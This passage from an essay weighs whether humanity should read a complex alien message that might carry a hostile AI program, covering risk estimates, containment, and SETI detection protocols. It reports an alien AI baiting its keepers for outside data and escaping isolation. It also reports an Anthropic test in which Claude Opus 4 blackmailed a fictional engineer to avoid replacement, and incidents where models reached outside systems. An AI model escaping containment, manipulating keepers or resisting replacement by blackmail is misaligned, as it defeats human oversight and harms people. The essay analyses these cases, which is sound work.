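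The keepers could withhold personal details, but the AI would probably need to know about human biology to find a cure for cancer. Turchin expects the message to contain bait that would lead people to give the AI data about the outside world. People would have to tell the AI more as they asked it for more kinds of help. The keepers could reduce this problem by asking only for mathematics, which requires little knowledge of humans and produces proofs that people can check without trusting the AI. Mathematics would be a small part of a galactic library, though perhaps a valuable one. The advantage may also be short-lived, since the AI in Hippke and Learned's story learns languages quickly.

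In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a misconfiguration left its models connected to the internet during security tests, and the models gained access to real outside systems. The incidents are evidence that people may fail to isolate an AI as they intended, but not that an AI can escape a properly isolated computer. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

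Cooper cites another test, from 2025, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 was given a fictional scenario and tried to avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer over a supposed affair. The result makes it more plausible that an AI would pressure its guard, but because the engineer was fictional, it does not show whether a real one would have given in.

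## How likely is a harmful message, and what should its receivers do?

Hippke and Learned estimate neither the risk nor the benefit of reading a message. They suggest only that malicious civilisations may be rare, so the first message is more likely to come from a friendly one. That would follow if all civilisations sent about the same number of messages.

### Rare senders, common messages

Turchin argues that a civilisation infected by a self-copying AI like Moravec's would devote much of its planet's resources to retransmitting the message, while healthy civilisations have other priorities. Turchin puts Earth's spending on messages to aliens at under a million dollars, about a hundred-millionth of its resources, and estimates that an infected civilisation would send ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. This implicitly assumes that the AI would spend a tenth of its resources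 on transmission.

If a fraction f of civilisations is infected, and each of these sends R times as many signals as a healthy one, then

harmful share of messages = fR ÷ (fR + 1 − f)

Suppose there is one infected civilisation for every ten million healthy ones, and each infected civilisation sends ten million times as many messages as a healthy one (R = 10 million). Half of all messages are then harmful. So Hippke and Learned can't infer that harmful messages are rare from the fact that harmful senders are rare.

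But Turchin estimates R from Earth alone. If healthy civilisations spent a ten-thousandth of their resources on messages, R would be 1,000 and only about one message in 10,000 would be harmful. A friendly AI might also ask its hosts to pass it on, so a self-copying message isn't necessarily an attack. Nobody knows whether f is above zero, though Turchin points out that one civilisation among billions could start the process, perhaps by accident.

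The scenario also requires that the AI be small enough to transmit, that interstellar travel be slow and that civilisations be far apart. Aliens who could travel at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after their own signal, so they would gain little by sending it. Turchin thinks an attack makes sense in two situations. In one, interstellar travel is impossible and many civilisations in our galaxy try to influence one another by radio. In the other, ships travel at 10 to 50 per cent of the speed of light, and civilisations are roughly a hundred million light years apart and rebuild whole galaxies to signal to one another.

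In either case, new victims must keep appearing, and most of them must die out before they become powerful. Turchin therefore draws the odd conclusion that a harmful message would be evidence that civilisations like ours usually go extinct anyway, which would make the attack less of a loss.

Turchin also expects messages to compete. Over five billion years, a message that crossed a hundred million light years at a time could go through 50 rounds of copying, and strong, easily found signals would become the most common. We should then see many of them, and Turchin acknowledges that we don't. He says viral messages are probably the dominant kind, but concludes that the risk "may be regarded as minor" because the necessary conditions are unlikely to occur together. These claims are compatible, because most messages could be harmful even if it is very unlikely that any will reach us.

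### An estimate and its critics

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the first draft of the video script *Could a single alien message destroy us*, attempted an overall figure in 2022. Barnett thought it 99 per cent likely that at least one objection makes the risk minimal. If none does, Barnett gave SETI a 10 to 20 per cent chance of directly causing human extinction within 1,000 years:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

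0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

The risk is therefore 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Barnett warns that this estimate is "highly non-robust". Someone who was 99.9 per cent sure the objections were right would estimate a tenth of that risk.

Barnett considers aliens who settle every star system they can reach, so their territory is a growing sphere. A larger sphere, growing at the speed of light, surrounds it and contains everyone their signals could have reached by now. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so aliens who expand at 90 per cent of light speed have settled 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, of the larger sphere. The remaining 27.1 per cent (Barnett's text mistakenly gives 28.1) is a shell where people could hear the aliens but have not yet met them.

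| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Volume settled | Volume that only signals have reached |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 3.0% |

These figures show how much the aliens would gain by broadcasting. If their ships travel at half the speed of light, signals cover eight times the volume that the ships do, but if the ships travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, signals cover only 3 per cent more. The figures don't give the chance that Earth is in such a shell, which depends on how common the aliens are.

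Fast expansion is therefore a good reason to think SETI is safe. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that fusion rockets could take an expanding civilisation to 80 per cent of light speed, and electromagnetic launchers called coilguns to 99 per cent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that we don't understand the physics well enough to be more than 90 per cent confident of speeds above 90 per cent of light speed. That seems fair, since nobody has built any of these machines.

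Another objection is that we have seen no sign of aliens. Aliens who had settled whole galaxies ought to be visible, and if they wanted attention they could build a beacon that ordinary sky surveys would detect, as they detect quasars. Barnett replies that the senders might hide the message from civilisations that are too young. If humans had received the code of an AI in 1932, when radio astronomy was beginning, they would have had decades to study it before they had a computer that could run it. Barnett admits that this idea is hard to believe. It also fits badly with Turchin's argument, because civilisations would find and copy a hidden message less often than an obvious one.

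One reader of Barnett's essay estimated the odds that aliens who had targeted humanity in particular would overcome each obstacle. The reader gave them a 1 per cent chance of writing code in a human language, 10 per cent of suiting it to human computers, 1 per cent of getting it here without losing bits, 1 per cent of finding enough computing power at the receiving end, and 10 per cent of getting past a cautious astronomer. Multiplied together, these give a chance of one in 100 million.

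The first two obstacles disappear if the message teaches its own programming language. Senders can deal with lost bits by repeating the signal. The last two obstacles are more serious, and by the reader's estimates they leave one chance in 1,000. But that figure applies only if the sender is hostile, and the 1 per cent for computing power seems low if a government runs the program rather than a hobbyist with a home computer.

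Another reader doubted that any message could mean the same thing to most of the civilisations that might pick it up. This is a good objection to a message that works only by persuasion, but a weaker one to a program, which can start from arithmetic and learn about its hosts later.

### Is the message worth the risk?

Barnett's estimate covers 1,000 years of listening, during which a message may never arrive. Someone who has just received one needs to know the risk given that it has arrived. If the chance of receiving a complex message in those 1,000 years is 1 per cent, an overall extinction risk of 0.1 per cent means a 10 per cent chance of extinction once such a message arrives.

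Let p be the chance that reading a particular message leads to catastrophe, B the benefit if it doesn't, and L the loss if it does. Destroying the message counts as zero. On average, reading is better than destroying when

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which is the same as

p < B ÷ (B + L)

If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the limit on the risk is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If it is a million times the benefit, the limit is about one in a million. So the risk has to be small compared with the ratio of benefit to loss, and the loss Hippke and Learned have in mind is human extinction. It isn't enough for them to say that the risk is very small and the benefit very large.

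Hippke's question to Universe Today, about a 1 per cent chance of death against a 99 per cent chance of a cure for all diseases, is an example of this calculation. The gamble is worth taking if the loss is less than 99 times the benefit. For humanity, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Disease kills tens of millions every year, so a cure would save that many lives within a few years. But anyone who also counts the generations who would never be born will probably put the loss at far more than 99 times the benefit, and should refuse the gamble.

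Receivers have more than these two choices. They could, for example, unpack the pictures but not the programs. Suppose such precautions cut the risk by 90 per cent and the benefit by 10 per cent. If the loss is still 1,000 times the full benefit, careful reading is worthwhile when the risk from careless reading is below about 0.9 per cent, nine times the earlier limit. Receivers can also store the message unread. If they can keep it safe, they give up only what they would have gained in the meantime, whereas destroying it gives up the benefit for ever.

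The calculation so far rests on the assumption that humanity is safe if it ignores the message. Turchin considers a civilisation that has a 1 per cent chance of surviving on its own and receives an AI that is equally likely to save it or kill it. Running the AI raises its chance of survival from 1 to 50 per cent. If survival is all that matters, a civilisation should run the code whenever the chance that the code kills it is lower than the chance that it dies anyway. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* draws on Christiano's similar argument that people should normally avoid alien signals, but that listening becomes a "Hail Mary" if they are about to build a hostile superintelligence themselves.

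The logic is sound, but it would be easy to misuse. Turchin's 50 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody knows humanity's chances without the message. A malicious sender would also want its victims to feel doomed. One bait on Turchin's list is a warning about an enemy civilisation, with plans for an installation that humanity must build to join a protective alliance. Receivers should therefore use evidence from outside the message to judge how much danger they are in.

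If the receivers insist on certainty that a message is safe, this is like making L infinite in the formula. The limit falls to zero, and no benefit, however large, can justify reading the message. Hippke and Learned's "risk averse case" works this way. But destroying a message also carries some risk if it might have held a warning or a cure that humanity needed, or if somebody else has a copy and runs it carelessly. If every option carries some risk, people can't use a rule that forbids all risk to choose between them.

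### Can anyone destroy or hide a message?

Hippke and Learned concede that nobody can contain a message that repeats. This greatly limits the advice in their abstract, because astronomers would find it hard to confirm a signal that did not repeat.

*Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) explains why the decision would probably come too late. To confirm a detection, astronomers have to tell other observatories where to look. Once they announce it, anyone with suitable equipment can record the signal. Astronomers may at first take it for a simple beacon and discover only later, with more sensitive instruments, that a weaker signal alongside it carries data. Compressed data can also look just like noise. By the time anyone knows the message is complex, people all over the world may have it or know how to get it.

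Two examples support this. News of a candidate signal called blc1 reached the press while astronomers were still analysing it, and the signal turned out to be radio interference. In a project called A Sign in Space, organisers released a simulated alien message for the public to decode. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but they needed another year to decode the picture in it.

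One receiver's restraint may then achieve very little. Suppose that ten other groups have the message and each has a 20 per cent chance of running it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

so an eleventh group that destroys its copy prevents nothing in 89 per cent of cases. It also loses the chance to study what the others are running.

### Turchin's rules and the Academy's

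Turchin wants to add rules to the Declaration of Principles that would keep most people from getting access to a message. The existing rules have favored sharing since the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Hippke and Learned quote a sentence about sharing recordings from its sixth principle, but the 2010 revision, reproduced in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, had dropped that sentence before they wrote. Their point still holds, because under the 2010 text discoverers should report any information content they detect and keep the data available for analysis. Turchin also quotes the 1989 wording.

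The current version of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026, differs from Turchin's proposals on nearly every point.

| Turchin's proposal | Declaration of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only the discoverers and a few trustees know where the signal comes from | Other observatories should help to confirm it, and a full public report follows |
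| Nobody publishes the full message or keeps it on a computer connected to the internet | The report includes any detected information content, and at least two archives in different places keep the data accessible |
| Nobody follows instructions or runs programs from a message | No rule |
| A satellite jams a dangerous signal, and nobody may download it again | Governments should protect the signal's frequencies from interference |
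| SETI waits until humans have a strong AI of their own, or moves to a single centre | No rule |

The Declaration calls for the "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data" and for "precautionary protocols", but neither phrase seems to be about dangerous code. The second comes in a sentence about protecting the evidence of a detection, alongside tamper-proof records, so the aim seems to be to protect the data rather than the people who receive it. Michael Garrett, the Manchester astrophysicist who led the revision, told Cooper in January 2026 that the new text did not expressly address the risk, though its instructions on archiving would reduce it indirectly. It is hard to see how they would, since good archives prevent loss and tampering but also put more copies within reach.

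Garrett's group decided against having institutions sign the Declaration. According to the International Academy of Astronautics' press release *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search for Extraterrestrial* (2026), more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the update. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report inviting more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and receiving 30 responses about its content, most of them favourable.

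Some of Turchin's proposals would be very hard to carry out. Keeping the source secret conflicts with confirming the signal. The ban on downloading the message extends to owning equipment that could receive it, which might include a one-metre dish if the signal is strong. Turchin thinks a pause in SETI is unlikely, and concedes that a human-made AI might fall victim to the alien one. The ban on running programs would be easier to carry out, because it wouldn't burden astronomers before a detection or require them to hide anything.

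### Secrecy or openness?

Garrett told Cooper that the concern about dangerous messages is "legitimate", but Cooper counts Garrett among the many scientists who think the risk is small. Garrett did not claim that quarantine would be perfect, since with a very advanced sender there would probably always be some risk of an outside connection. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett prefers careful stewardship of a message to leaving it unread. Garrett also sees more immediate dangers on Earth, such as people misreading a harmless message and acting on the mistake.

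States are another danger. Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) attributes the harm SETI could do to competition between great powers. That year, Wisian and Traphagan argued that governments might fight to monopolize an alien message, and proposed that radio observatories adopt security like that of nuclear power plants.

*Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) replies that a monopoly is highly unlikely. The signal would have to be rich in information but so weak that only the largest telescopes could receive it, and contain science new enough to give one country dominance but simple enough to use at once. A medieval scholar, for example, could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons. But governments might believe that a rival was about to gain a monopoly, and heavy security at observatories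 would encourage this belief. The paper therefore recommends sharing data openly.

Cooper likewise thinks the greatest risk may be people hoarding or fighting over the information, and notes that military scientists might not share a discovery as civilians would. Garrett raises the same concern about large companies, some of which have the computing power and even the receivers to pursue a signal alone, and have no duty to disclose what they find.

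Publishing a message openly makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives everyone access to any program in the message, a risk this debate mostly overlooks. One commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us* expects that within 12 hours of publication dozens of people would be running an alien AI on their own computers, which is plausible only if the AI is small.

The script recommends that a committee review any message before release and decide whether to seal it for decades. Other commenters object that a committee could hardly outwit a superior intelligence, that other countries would record the signal within a couple of years, and that a small group with secret alien technology might try to seize power. The last objection is strong because it depends only on useful technology and ordinary ambition, whereas the committee guards against a harmful message that may not exist.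 A short delay might still be worthwhile if the reviewers used it to find out whether the message contained programs and to warn people before anyone could run them.

A rule about running code would be compatible with openness. In its Declaration, the Academy already asks SETI researchers to send no reply until international consultations have taken place, and it could also ask them to run no received program until then. Such a rule would not stop a determined company or a curious hobbyist, but it would give careful researchers an agreed reason to wait, which they now lack. The Academy plans to supplement the Declaration with guidelines on best practice, and Garrett has proposed that they cover information-rich messages.
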